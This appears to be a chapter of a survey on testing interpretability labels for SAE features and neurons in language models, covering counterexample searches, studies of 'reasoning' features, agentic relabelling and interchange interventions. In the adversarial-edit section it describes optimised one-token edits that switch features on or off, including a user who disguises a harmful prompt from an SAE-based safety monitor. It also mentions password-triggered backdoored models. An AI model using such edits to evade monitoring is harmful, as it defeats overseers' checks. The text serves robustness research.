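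### How the search works

Two models take part. The target model contains the feature, and the search model writes the texts. Before the search starts, the researcher gives the search model the written definition of the label, some activating examples and the activation at each of their tokens. Each round then has four steps:

1. The search model states what it thinks the feature detects.
2. It writes texts on which that guess and the label disagree. Some contain the suspected cue but fall outside the label, while others fall under the label but lack the cue.
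3. A program runs the texts through the target model and records the feature's activation on each.
4. The search model reads the results, revises its guess and starts the next round.

Two rounds on the invented "apology" feature might produce these results:

| Round | Search model's guess | Text (invented) | Activation, % of maximum | Result under "apology" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the word "sorry" | The garden was a sorry sight. | 85 | false alarm |
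| 1 | the word "sorry" | I apologise for shouting at you. | 0 | miss |
| 1 | the word "sorry" | Forgive me for shouting at you. | 60 | correct |
| 2 | "sorry" or "forgive" | The bank will forgive the loan in May. | 62 | false alarm |

The first-round guess doesn't explain why the feature fires on "Forgive me for shouting at you", so the search model adds "forgive" to its guess and tests that word outside an apology. The vase grid could at most have hinted at this second cue, because it crossed apologies only with "sorry".

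The search needs nothing from the target model except its activations. It also produces readable text, which gradient-based searches often don't.

### Searching to refute a label and searching to improve it

To refute a label, a researcher keeps it fixed throughout the search and counts every false alarm or miss against it. Only the search model's guess about what actually activates the feature changes. To improve the label, the researcher revises it after each counterexample. For example, "apology" might become "the words *sorry* and *forgive*", and the sentence about the bank would no longer be an error.

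Like the label revised after the vase grid, an improved label needs testing on new texts.

Narrowing a label can also easily raise its score without making it a better description of the feature. The invented feature fires on nearly every text that contains "I'm so sorry", so a label naming only that phrase would have almost no misses, but it would leave out most of the texts that make the feature fire. A search meant to improve a label therefore also has to look for texts that make the feature fire but don't fit the label.

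### Testing features for "reasoning"

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) used such a search to refute a label (*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, ICML). Other researchers had looked for "reasoning" features by comparing activations on step-by-step solutions with activations on other text. But these solutions also contain many typical words and phrases, such as "wait" and "let us consider", so a feature that responds to these would stand out in the same comparison.

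They require a genuine reasoning feature to meet three criteria:

- **Reasoning specificity.** It fires reliably on text that involves reasoning and much less on other text.
- **Non-spurious correlation.** It doesn't fire on other text merely because that text contains phrases typical of reasoning.
- **Semantic invariance.** It stays stable when a paraphrase changes the wording and style but keeps the logic.

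To find candidates for the first criterion, they took 1,000 reasoning texts and 1,000 passages from the Pile, a large collection of general text. Each text had at most 64 tokens. They recorded each feature's highest activation in each text and compared the two groups with Cohen's *d*, the difference between two means divided by their pooled standard deviation:

$$d=\frac{\bar{a}_{\text{reasoning}}-\bar{a}_{\text{other}}}{s_{\text{pooled}}}$$

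The researchers took the 100 features with the highest *d* as candidates. They repeated this in 22 configurations. The 14 main ones cover two Gemma 3 models at three layers each and a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model at one layer, each combined with two reasoning datasets, one mathematical and one general. Six more cover three older models, and two use other ways of ranking the features. One of the 22 yielded only 78 candidates.

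### Token injection

For the second criterion, the researchers took the tokens that most strongly activated a candidate and inserted them into ordinary text. They tried eight methods, such as putting three tokens at the start of a passage, spreading them through it, or inserting them with the words that often precede them. This time they computed *d* between 500 passages with insertions and 500 without. They classified the feature by the largest *d* from any of the eight methods.

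Adding up the results of the 14 main configurations gives the following totals. A feature counts twice if both datasets selected it.

| Largest shift after an insertion | Class | Candidates |
|---|---|---|
| *d* of 0.8 or more | token-driven | 614 (44%) |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | partially token-driven | 167 (12%) |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | weakly token-driven | 255 (18%) |
| below 0.2, or not significant | context-dependent | 364 (26%) |

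The paper's headline figure is that 45% to 90% of the candidates in each main configuration activated after injection, with the top three classes combined. Including the other eight configurations widens the range to 43%–96%.

The word "activated" also overstates the effect in the weakest class. If activations followed a bell curve, a passage with insertions would have a higher activation than a random unaltered passage about 56% of the time at a *d* of 0.2 and about 71% of the time at a *d* of 0.8, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The strongest evidence that tokens drive the features therefore comes from the 44% in the top class.

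Choosing the largest of eight shifts makes finding an effect more likely, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the result. With 500 passages in each group, a feature with no real response would reach a *d* of 0.2 in at least one of the eight tests less than 1% of the time.

A bigger concern is that Ma and colleagues compared the altered passages only with unaltered ones, not with passages that contained three unrelated tokens. Some of the shift could come from disrupting the text, especially since putting tokens at the start had the largest effect for about 70% of features in the configuration they examined. In that configuration, insertions raised the average activation from 417 to 550, close to the 558 for reasoning text. But the median rose from 26 to 69, less than half the 144 for reasoning text, so the inserted tokens did not fully reproduce the usual response.

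### The search for false alarms and misses

The researchers then searched for counterexamples to up to 20 context-dependent features from each configuration. They gave Gemini 3 Pro each feature's top tokens and several reasoning texts with their activations. The model generated a hypothesis about what activates the feature and ten texts per round. Five were non-reasoning texts that fitted the hypothesis, and five were paraphrases of the reasoning examples that activated the feature most strongly.

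A non-reasoning text counted as a false alarm if its activation exceeded half of the feature's maximum on the reasoning texts. A paraphrase counted as a miss if its activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. Activations between these thresholds counted as neither, so small fluctuations could not produce a counterexample. The search ended once it had found three false alarms and three misses, or after ten rounds.

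One feature in Gemma 3 4B fired strongly on worked problems that began with phrases like "First, I need to identify". Gemini 3 Pro found a false alarm in a text beginning "First, I need to wipe the table. It is covered in crumbs from dinner." It found a miss in a paraphrased division problem: "To calculate the share for each friend divide the 9 cookies by 3 people." The feature seems to respond to the opening phrase whether or not reasoning follows.

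Across the 14 main configurations, the researchers analysed 248 features in this way and classified none as a genuine reasoning feature. Gemini 3 Pro rated 236 of them, with high confidence, as confounds, meaning features that track something correlated with reasoning. The researchers also found no genuine reasoning features among the 126 from the other eight configurations. Many features responded to planning phrases such as "Let's break down" or to formal openings such as "We are given".

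Ranking features on the two reasoning datasets also produced mostly different lists. For the Gemma 3 models, only 11 to 32 of the top 100 features appeared in both. A general reasoning feature should rank highly on both datasets, so the small overlap is further evidence that many candidates track the style or subject matter of one dataset.

### Why a sparse autoencoder might keep the cue and lose the rest

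Ma and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to expect such features. They model the activation vector of a reasoning text as

$$h=a\,v_1+b\,g$$

Here *v*₁ is a direction for a cue that appears in every reasoning text, such as the word "wait". The vector *g* represents everything that varies between reasoning texts, spread randomly over *k* − 1 other directions. The numbers *a* and *b* set the sizes of the two parts.

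An SAE with a penalty on the sum of its feature values has to decide how much of *h* to keep. If its feature directions match the *k* directions exactly, the best solution shrinks each coordinate by λ/2, where λ is the weight of the penalty, and sets anything smaller than λ/2 to zero. The cue coordinate therefore becomes max(*a* − λ/2, 0). Each of the other coordinates has a typical size of only *b*/√(*k* − 1), so more of them fall below the cutoff as *k* grows. The expected sum of their squares after shrinking is at most

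$$b^2\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u},\qquad u=\frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

For example, let *a* and *b* both be 1 and λ be 0.5. The cue coordinate falls from 1 to 0.75, so 56% of its square survives however many other directions there are. The exact formula behind the bound gives these values for the varying part:

| Other directions | Typical size of each coordinate | Share of the squared total that survives |
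|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.25 | 15% |
| 64 | 0.125 | 1.2% |
| 144 | 0.083 | 0.04% |

A similar bound holds for TopK SAEs, which can retain only a small part of something spread over many directions.

The argument assumes that reasoning is variation with no direction of its own. The mathematics doesn't require *v*₁ to stand for a word, so if the target model had one stable direction for reasoning, the same calculation would preserve it as easily as it preserves "wait". The theory therefore shows how an SAE could favour cues, but it doesn't establish that reasoning lacks a stable direction. Ma and colleagues present the theory as motivation for their experiments and say that it doesn't fully describe how SAEs train.

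### How strong the evidence against these features is

A search that stops after three false alarms and three misses shows that counterexamples exist, but not how common they are. Ten rounds allow 50 attempts at each kind of error. If a feature responds wrongly to only 10% of the texts in each group, independently each time, about 79% of searches will still find at least three errors of each kind. Those searches would count the feature as a failure, even though being right on 90% of texts written to fool it would be impressive.

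The speed of the searches suggests that the real features had error rates well above 10%. Ma and colleagues give the number of rounds for 153 features, and 115 of them (75%) needed at most two. For a feature with a 10% error rate, the search would end that early less than 1% of the time. This is only a rough comparison, because the texts in a search resemble one another and later ones build on earlier results. But rare errors probably don't explain most of the failures. Three features reached the ten-round limit, and the evidence against those is weaker.

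Searching for counterexamples doesn't measure errors on ordinary text. A feature that fires on "First, I need to wipe the table" may still separate worked solutions from news articles very well, as the selection step had already shown.

Another problem is that Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the counterexamples and made the final classification. The researchers report no independent check that the non-reasoning texts lacked reasoning or that the paraphrases kept it, and some printed examples are doubtful. One text in the non-reasoning group begins "First, I need to determine if the car tires are properly inflated" and goes on to work out which tyre looks low, which many people would call practical reasoning.

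Some paraphrases have the opposite problem. One feature fired on a passage where the writer deliberates about which areas of AI to mention. The apparent paraphrase is "Current trends in technology highlight Generative AI as a rapidly advancing field". It keeps the conclusion but drops the deliberation, so this isn't a clear case of the feature missing its concept. The example about sharing cookies is much better because its paraphrase still includes the reasoning behind the division.

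No feature already known to track reasoning went through the same procedure, in the main experiments or in the appendix, so we can't tell whether any feature could have passed. A detector built from human judgements of which texts contain reasoning could serve as a control. If it failed too, the criteria or the judge would be too strict.

The choice of candidates also limits the result. Text from the Pile differs from worked solutions in style as well as in reasoning, so selecting for a large *d* favours features that respond to style. The backtracking features in *Beyond Token Scale* may have had the same problem. According to the appendix, the researchers truncated the reasoning texts to 64 tokens. If they kept the start of each text, planning phrases would be especially common. A better reasoning feature might exist outside the top 100 in an SAE with at least 16,384 features.

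Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to the kinds of features they selected and the settings they studied. It concerns claims that a single feature represents reasoning and nothing else. Their results leave open the possibility that a feature responds to both a cue and some aspect of reasoning, or that the model spreads reasoning over many features or represents it non-linearly. They show convincingly that a large difference in a feature's response to worked solutions and general text isn't enough to justify the label "reasoning".

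### The steering experiment

The researchers also ran a small experiment to test whether amplifying a candidate feature changes the model's performance. They took Gemma 3 12B's three highest-ranked features from the mathematical dataset and separately added each one's direction to the model's activations at twice the feature's maximum strength. They then tested the model on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition math problems, and GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

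| Feature amplified | GPQA accuracy | AIME accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| none | 37.9% | 26.7% |
| 578 | 33.3% | 26.7% |
| 0 | 20.2% | 10.0% |
| 1053 | 13.6% | 20.0% |

Feature 1053 cut GPQA accuracy by almost two thirds, to 13.6%, so the abstract's description of these changes as minimal fits only feature 578. Random guessing among GPQA's four options would score about 25%, so the lower score suggests that the model often failed to give a usable answer. Adding a direction at twice its maximum strength may simply have disrupted the model, and the experiment didn't include a lower strength that could test this.

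The results are therefore weak evidence, because worse answers don't show whether a feature encodes reasoning or only a cue. The researchers call the experiment supplementary and say that steering performance doesn't reliably show whether a feature encodes reasoning.

### Agents that revise the label

Other researchers use the same kind of loop to write better labels. They call their systems agents because a language model chooses what to test next. They compare the resulting labels with one-pass labels, which a model writes after reading the top examples once.

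*SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) starts with four competing explanations for each feature and tests them separately. GPT-5 writes a text that should activate the feature if an explanation is right. Based on the resulting activation, it accepts the explanation, rejects it, refines it, or keeps it and tries another text. If several explanations remain, the final label can include all of them, which helps with features that respond to more than one thing.

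One feature in Qwen3-4B had the label "English negative contractions using 'n't'". It did not activate on "won't" or "don't", so SAGE narrowed the label to "can't". A feature in Gemma 2 2B had a label about locks in multithreaded code. SAGE tested it on "He turned the lock on the door" and found no activation above the baseline, so the new label explicitly excludes ordinary locks.

Han and colleagues tested 120 features from three models. Generative accuracy, which measures how reliably texts written from a label activate the feature, averaged 0.30 for Neuronpedia-style labels and 0.59 for SAGE's. Predictive accuracy, which measures how well a label predicts activations on held-out text, rose only from 0.64 to 0.71. Generative accuracy may have risen more partly because narrowing a label can raise it even if the new label leaves out other inputs that activate the feature. The rise in predictive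 accuracy is better evidence that SAGE's labels describe the features more fully.

*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes FeatureExplainer, which gives controls a larger role. For each candidate label, it writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 matched controls that should not. It then ranks the labels by their average position on seven measures, including detection, the size of the difference in activation and a language model's rating. It uses the weakest scores to guide the next revision. For one feature, the label written in one pass described expressions of knowledge about technology and troubleshooting, while the revised labels identified informal French phrasing as the main trigger.

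The main comparison ranked the one-pass label alongside up to four revised labels. The table shows how often a revised label came first.

| Model that revised the labels | Features | Revised label ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 1,600 | 63.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 300 | 79.2% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 60 | 83.3% |

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando interpret this as a consistent improvement, but they don't adjust for comparing four revised labels with a single one-pass label. If all five were equally good, one of the revised labels would rank first for about 80% of features. The win rates for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet were close to this figure, and the rate for GPT-4o mini was well below it, so these results aren't evidence that revision improved the typical label. A fairer test would compare the one-pass label with only the final revision, on new texts.

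Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, present DAFI, which scores misses and false alarms equally. DeepSeek-V4-Pro writes texts that should activate the feature, together with texts on closely related subjects that should not. If *A* is the share of the first group on which the feature fires and *B* is the share of the second group on which it stays silent, the input score is their harmonic mean:

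$$S_{\text{in}}=\frac{2AB}{A+B}$$

A label must do well on both *A* and *B* to score well. If *A* is 100% and *B* is 20%, the score is 33%, while the ordinary average would be 60%. DAFI also writes separate descriptions of what the feature does to the model's output.

DAFI can look for triggers without using a stored set of examples. It inserts each of the roughly 256,000 tokens in Gemma 2's vocabulary into a short template and records which ones activate the feature. For one feature, the 45 examples on Neuronpedia mostly contained the English word "the", but the scan also found Italian forms such as "nella" ("in the") that were absent from those examples. No token activated a second feature on its own, but when DAFI put "Despite" before each token, 39 of them did, including "flawless" and "reassurance".

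Over 250 features in Gemma 2 2B, revision raised the input score from 83.3% for DAFI's own initial labels to 93.3%. Sensitivity on the generated texts rose from 86.6% to 94.1%, and correct silence on the related texts rose from 80.2% to 92.6%. On a subset of 100 features, Liu and colleagues also compared DAFI with SAGE:

| Score on 100 features | SAGE | DAFI |
|---|---|---|
| Fires on texts under the label | 84.6% | 91.6% |
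| Silent on related texts outside the label | 72.8% | 91.2% |
| Input score | 78.3% | 91.4% |

Most of the difference comes from false alarms. This fits how the two systems work, since SAGE mainly writes texts that should activate the feature. But DAFI revised its labels to raise this score and SAGE did not, so the comparison favours DAFI.

There are other reasons to treat DAFI's figures with caution. It computes a new activation threshold for each version of a label instead of fixing one in advance. It also keeps the best of up to ten rounds, chosen by the same scores that guided the revisions. Liu and colleagues had a second model check the scores for the output descriptions, but not the input scores. The texts written for a label could therefore reflect how DeepSeek-V4-Pro interprets the label.

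### When to stop searching

Reporting only the best round can make a mediocre label look excellent. Suppose that a feature fires on 80% of the texts that fit its label and that each round tests ten new ones. The chance that it fires on all ten in one round is about 11%, but the chance that this happens at least once in ten rounds is about 68%. The best of ten rounds would therefore often show a sensitivity of 100%, when the true figure is 80%.

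FeatureExplainer stops searching once the top label stays the same for consecutive rounds, its average rank hardly improves and new controls reveal no further false alarms. This avoids running rounds that change nothing, but the search may end with a wrong label because the search model has stopped producing useful new tests. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando note that models are generally worse at writing informative tests for abstract or context-dependent features, which are often the ones with the most doubtful labels.

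For the invented "apology" feature, the researcher could set a limit of ten rounds before starting, with five attempted false alarms and five attempted misses in each. People who haven't seen the activations would decide whether each text is an apology. The researcher would record every attempt so that others can see how hard the counterexamples were to find.

If the search finds that "forgive" causes false alarms, the researcher can write 50 new sentences that contain the word but no apology. The share of these sentences on which the feature fires is its false-alarm rate for that cue. To estimate how often the error will occur in customer emails, the researcher also needs to know how common such sentences are in those emails.

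If all 50 attempts to cause a false alarm fail, and we treat them as independent, the search model's true success rate could still be as high as 5.8% at the 95% confidence level. That limit applies only to the kinds of text this search model writes, so a different search model, or the same one with different starting examples, might find a counterexample in its first round.

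## Searching for counterexamples by optimising the input

A language model searching for counterexamples writes the kind of text a person might write. An algorithm with access to the target model's internal calculations can search more widely by estimating how each possible change to an input would affect the feature, making a promising change and repeating. This finds counterexamples that nobody would guess, but many are barely readable, and it may then be unclear whether the label applies.

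### What the search optimises

Write *a*(*x*) for the feature's activation on a text *x*, and *d*(*x*, *x*′) for the smallest number of single-token insertions, deletions and replacements that turn *x* into *x*′. The search looks for the edited text that changes the feature most without exceeding a limit *ε* on the edit:

$$\max_{x'}\ |a(x')-a(x)|\quad\text{subject to}\quad d(x,x')\le\varepsilon$$

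To find misses of the invented "apology" feature, a researcher starts from an apology on which the feature fires and edits the text to lower the activation. To find false alarms, the researcher starts from a text without an apology and tries to raise the activation. The limit on how much the text can change is meant to keep its meaning roughly constant, since a search for misses could otherwise just delete the apology.

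The search uses the model's gradient, which measures how the activation responds to very small changes in the input, to choose edits. With Gemma 2's vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, a ten-token sentence has about 2.6 million possible one-token replacements. The gradient ranks them all at once, so the search needs to run the model on only a few.

This ranking is rough, because replacing a token is not a small change. In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) checked the ranking on SAE features in Gemma 2 2B. Among highly ranked replacements, exact rank hardly predicted whether a replacement would raise the activation, although the largest increases came disproportionately from the top of the ranking.

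Searches also get stuck, so a single search that finds no counterexample is weak evidence that none exists. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, ran the same search 60 times on one neuron of Pythia-12B, each time from a different random text. The highest activation in each run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2.

### What a one-token edit can do

Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that replacing or appending a single optimised token could manipulate SAE features in most of the situations they tried. They tested SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3 8B on four collections of short texts, such as news headlines and film reviews. The results are averages over all positions in the text, so an attacker who picked the best position would do at least as well.

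In one test of the whole set of active features, a single optimised token left only about 20% to 30% of the most active features in common with the original text. Optimising the input to imitate an unrelated text instead nearly doubled the overlap with that text's features.

For individual features, Li and colleagues mostly chose targets they knew could change. To switch a feature on, for example, they picked one that was inactive on the original text but strongly active on an unrelated text. The search manipulated over 60% of the selected features, and about 90% when the aim was to switch them off. It consistently failed to switch on the features with the lowest activation on the original text. Many of these are probably dead features, which don't fire on any text.

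The researchers also had GPT-4.1-mini write 50 versions of each text, each with one word replaced by a synonym. The overlap with the original set of active features fell by about 30%, but none of the selected features switched on or off. It means little that none switched on, because the optimised search had failed on the same kind of feature. It is more informative that none switched off, because the features selected for that test were the most active ones. The features that did change were probably weaker ones close to the cutoff, as in the paraphrasing experiment by Huang, Jiang and colleagues.

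The choice of token position limits what we can conclude about a label from the 90% success rate. Li and colleagues added a short instruction after each text and read the features at the instruction's last token, whereas the specification for "apology" uses the highest activation at any token. The success rate would probably be lower under that rule. If the feature fires on "sorry" at the start of a sentence, editing the words after it cannot change that activation, because the model processes text from left to right.

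In a smaller case study, Li and colleagues examined two easily interpretable features at the words where they fired. They silenced each feature at a target word by editing an earlier word. But they used a separate edit for each target word, so these examples don't show that one edit can silence a feature throughout a sentence.

Li and colleagues tested whether the edits disrupted the model's own representations. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers applied directly to the model's activations, to detect four broad properties, such as whether a headline is about business. The probes were at least 90% accurate on the original texts. After the edits, the share of cases they missed rose by 0 to 4.5 percentage points.

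This is good evidence that the edits left the general subject intact inside the model. It is weaker evidence that they preserved the concept behind a particular feature, which may be much narrower than "business". For the invented feature, a researcher could train a probe to detect apologies and run it on every edited apology. If the probe and human readers still detect an apology but the feature does not activate, the feature has missed an apology that the model still represents.

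### A small edit can reverse the meaning

Li and colleagues state the link between edits and meaning as an assumption. Let *f* be an ideal function that assigns each text its true concepts, and let *d*_c measure how far apart two sets of concepts are. They assume that there are positive constants *L*₁ and *L*₂ for which

$$L_1\,d(x,x')\le d_c\big(f(x),f(x')\big)\le L_2\,d(x,x')$$

In text, the number of edited tokens is a poor guide to how much the meaning has changed. For example, adding "not" to "I am sorry I shouted at you" changes one token but removes the apology. If the "apology" feature then stops activating, that is correct, but the search would count the edit as a counterexample.

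The right-hand inequality can still hold in this example, but only if *L*₂ is too large for the inequality to be useful. If differences in meaning have a maximum, *L*₂ can equal that maximum, and then no edit violates the inequality, even if changing one token changes the meaning completely. The left-hand inequality fails for exact synonyms and for long paraphrases that keep the meaning, because they change the text without changing what it means.

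Some of the published edits change the meaning of the text. One turns a headline about falling sales into one about falling defences. Another switches off a feature by replacing the word "percent" in a report on share prices with an unrelated noun. The paper identifies this feature only by number, but if it tracks percentages, it should switch off. The success rates therefore measure how easily features change, not how often their labels are wrong.

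People have to check each counterexample, and the question they are asked can affect their judgement. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) counts an edited text as valid if people assign it the same class as they assign the original. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) recommends asking whether the edit preserves the meaning, rather than whether the two texts are similar, because readers may call them similar just because only a few words differ.

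Whether an edit changes a text's meaning is too broad a question for testing a label. Changing "vase" to "lamp" in an apology alters its meaning, but the label "apology" still applies. Reviewers should see only the edited text and decide whether it contains an apology, with "can't tell" as a third option. The researcher should report the "can't tell" answers separately.

### Whether unnatural inputs count against a label

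If the search stops the invented feature from activating by inserting a programming term into an apology that readers still recognise, then on a strict reading this refutes the label, because a label is a claim about every input. The argument is strongest where someone may choose the input to fool the feature, since having to include one odd word is unlikely to deter them. Li and colleagues describe such a user, who makes a harmful prompt look harmless to a safety system built on SAE features.

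The opposing view treats a label as a claim only about meaningful text. People learn what counts as an apology from what others say and write, so there may be no correct answer to whether a string of unrelated fragments is one. On this view, the label doesn't cover such a string, so the feature's response to it isn't an error.

Research on image models gives this view some support. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks in which optimised images showed arbitrary patterns unrelated to the networks' behaviour on natural images. They also found that ordinary networks process optimised images very differently from natural ones. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), people used example images to predict which of two new images would activate part of a network more strongly.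 Optimised examples helped them predict better than chance, but natural examples helped more.

One possible cause is that feature directions overlap, so an unusual input can raise a feature's activation through the combined effect of many other features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) reports that optimised images activated more SAE features than clean images in an image classifier. In the deepest layer tested, an iterative attack activated 2.8 times as many, while a simpler attack made almost no difference. If the same happens in language models, some counterexamples result from interference between features and are weak evidence of what the feature tracks in ordinary text.

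Text that looks like gibberish can still contain the concept. Cardoso and colleagues had three raters, one of them an author, judge texts from a search with no fluency requirement. The higher the activation, the more clearly the raters recognised the feature's pattern (a correlation of 0.65). When the activation exceeded that of the strongest natural example, the pattern was nearly always recognisable. The raters also saw a description of the feature and natural examples, which made the pattern easier to spot. Still, a high activation on garbled text is often a correct response to something in it.

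The two views conflict less once we state which inputs the claim covers. The specification for "apology" covers emails, letters and text messages, so it excludes a string of fragments. A "deception" alarm has to cover anything a deceiver could send that would still deceive its reader. That includes a readable lie with one strange word, and probably excludes complete nonsense unless the reader is another machine.

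An input outside the population can still suggest a new test. Thompson and colleagues replaced each token of an optimised text and measured how far the activation fell, which shows which tokens the feature depends on. If one of these tokens is an ordinary word, the researcher can put it into normal sentences and see whether the error persists. If it does, the label has failed on text that both sides accept as a fair test.

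### Requiring fluent text

Another way to get counterexamples that both sides accept is to make the search itself prefer natural text. Thompson and colleagues do this with evolutionary prompt optimisation (EPO), which subtracts a penalty for improbable wording from the activation:

$$\max_x\ \left[a(x)-\lambda H(x)\right],\qquad H(x)=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Here *p* is the probability that a language model assigns to each token, given the tokens before it. *H*, the cross-entropy, is low for predictable text and high for gibberish. The weight *λ* sets how much fluency matters. EPO runs the search with several values of *λ* at once, so the researcher can see how much activation falls as fluency rises.

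The perplexity of the optimised inputs varied greatly among six neurons in Pythia-12B, as the table shows. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power *H*. A typical 12-token excerpt from the Pile has a perplexity of about 40.

| Layer of the neuron | Highest activation at a perplexity below 100 | Highest activation found | Perplexity of that text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.59 | 6.71 | 156,520 |
| 7 | 0.22 | 3.41 | 3,100 |
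| 12 | 4.95 | 6.78 | 14,559 |
| 17 | 3.03 | 3.62 | 7,854 |
| 22 | 2.60 | 5.41 | 1,666 |
| 27 | 3.02 | 4.59 | 1,559 |

The fluent texts reached 84% of the highest activation for the neuron in layer 17, but only 6% for the one in layer 7. Each neuron had only one run, so some of this variation may come from searches that got stuck.

Another neuron responds to "for example" and similar phrases. The searches found triggers for it that would rarely appear in a sample of text, including misspellings of "example" and some texts that combined two of these phrases, which activated it especially strongly. These triggers show more of the neuron's range than its usual top examples do. But a search for the maximum activation would tend to miss the many unrelated things that the neuron responded to at activations below 5.

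Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025), in *ContextBench*, applied fluent search to 205 SAE features in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They added two versions of EPO: in one, GPT-4o periodically rewrites the texts, and in the other, a second language model fills in new words around the tokens that activate the feature most. They counted a text as fluent if its cross-entropy was between 3 and 9, because very low values often mean that it repeats a word. These are their results for 102 Gemma features, with activations divided by that of the strongest example from a text corpus:

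| Source of the texts | Average activation of fluent texts | Share of texts in the fluent range |
|---|---|---|
| EPO | 3.11 | 90% |
| EPO with rewriting by GPT-4o | 3.56 | 86% |
| EPO with new words filled in | 3.79 | 86% |
| Gradient search without a fluency penalty | 2.11 | 41% |
| GPT-4o alone | 0.45 | 43% |
| Strong examples from the corpus | 0.85 | 79% |

Among fluent texts, EPO achieved a higher activation than the search without a fluency penalty on 92% of features. When Cardoso and colleagues compared the two methods without considering fluency, the search without a penalty achieved a higher activation on 63% of features, helped by the six independent attempts they gave it. In their experiments, a fluency penalty lowered activations without making the texts noticeably easier to interpret. This weakens one argument for fluent search, but fluency is still useful for testing labels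 because readers can say more confidently whether a label applies to a fluent text.

The range from 3 to 9 is generous. A cross-entropy of 9 corresponds to a perplexity of about 8,100. Thompson and colleagues treated text as normal only if its cross-entropy was below 6, a perplexity of about 400. Under that stricter limit, examples from a corpus of 100 million tokens did slightly better than EPO at activating random directions in Pythia. The two papers used different models and targets, but part of EPO's lead in *ContextBench* may come from text that most readers would find odd. However, Graham and colleagues found that cross-entropy agreed closely with human ratings of fluency on a small set of examples.

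GPT-4o was given only the feature's description and strongest corpus examples, with no feedback on its own texts, so its low score isn't evidence against the language-model searches described earlier. One feature fired mostly on the number "1", which GPT-4o missed because it relied on Neuronpedia's description, while EPO discovered it. Another feature's top examples mostly mentioned recent celebrities, but EPO found that famous people from the past activated it even more strongly.

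Fluent search can also find trivial solutions. In a separate task, Graham and colleagues used EPO to edit stories so that a chosen word became the likely continuation. In 8 of the 20 stories they inspected, EPO simply inserted that word. A search on the hypothetical "apology" feature would probably insert "sorry" in the same way, and the researcher would learn nothing new. The researcher can forbid "sorry" and "forgive", which are already known cues, and see what else makes the feature fire.

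This setup tests only for false alarms. A search for misses still needs the limit on edits, because a fluent text about trains also leaves the feature inactive.

Counterexamples that need several words at once are harder to find. Graham and colleagues trained models to give wrong answers whenever a password appeared, then tried to recover the password by using EPO to find inputs that made wrong answers more likely. EPO recovered a one-token password in 5.1% of attempts and never recovered a two- or three-token password. A search that changes one token at a time gets no signal until the whole phrase is present, so it could also miss a combination of words that is the only input on which a feature misfires.

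## Intervening on the feature inside the model

All the tests so far change the input and measure the feature. They can show that a feature *encodes* a concept, meaning that its value varies with the concept across inputs, but not that the model *uses* the feature, meaning that later calculations depend on its value. A feature could pass every input test for "apology" while the model relies on something else to recognise apologies.

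Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a network small enough to check by hand. From an input number *x*, it computes three hidden values, *h*₁ = *x*, *h*₂ = 0 and *h*₃ = *x*, and combines them into the output:

$$y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3$$

The output always equals *x*. Both *h*₁ and *h*₃ track the input perfectly, so no choice of inputs can tell them apart. But the network uses only *h*₃. Setting *h*₃ to 5 makes the output 5, while changing *h*₁ has no effect because its weight is zero.

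For an alarm that reads a feature, it is enough that the feature encodes the concept. Whether the model also uses the feature matters when someone claims that the model recognises apologies through it, or wants to change the model's behaviour by editing it.

### Swapping a value between two inputs

An interchange intervention runs the model on one input while setting a feature to the value it takes on another. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* illustrates it with a neuron labelled as being about years:

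1. Run the model on a source input, "The year after 2000 is", and record the neuron's value.
2. Run the model on a base input, "The year after 2023 is", with the neuron set to the recorded value.
3. Read the next word. If the neuron carries the year, the model should now answer 2001. If it still answers 2024, the neuron doesn't carry the year in this task.

Any other answer, such as 1987, would show that the neuron affects the output but not that it carries the year. In symbols, let *M*(*s*) be the model's run on source *s*, *z* the value of neuron *a* in that run, and *τ* the function that reads off the answer. The claim is that for every base *b* and source *s* in the test,

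$$\tau\big(M_{a\leftarrow z}(b)\big)=\tau\big(M(s)\big)$$

Interchange intervention accuracy is the percentage of base and source pairs for which this holds. The model has to solve the task without intervention, since otherwise a wrong answer may only mean that it can't do the task.

In 2023, Huang and colleagues applied this test to GPT-2 XL and the labels GPT-4 had written for its neurons. They grouped about 80,000 neurons under four concepts: numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations. They tested the model on tasks such as converting miles to kilometres, putting a verb into the past tense and naming a country's capital. For each task, they ranked the neurons by their labels and the labels' scores, by the measured correlation between activation and the concept, and at random. They then swapped the values of a growing share of neurons from the top of each ranking.

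Neurons chosen by label did about as well as random ones on most tasks. Only those chosen by labels about numbers did better. Neurons chosen by correlation did far better everywhere, and in the first layer the top 20% of them accounted for 80% of the effect. That 20% was still hundreds of neurons, and the researchers found no task in which changing a single neuron was enough.

The comparison somewhat favours the correlation ranking, because the researchers computed it on the test inputs, while the labels came from other text. The comparison still suggests that carefully measuring what a neuron responds to can help find neurons that matter, even if the written labels can't. The failure of single neurons is weaker evidence against the labels, since a neuron may contribute to an answer without being able to change it alone. Like the audit of these labels, this result concerns single neurons,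 not SAE features.

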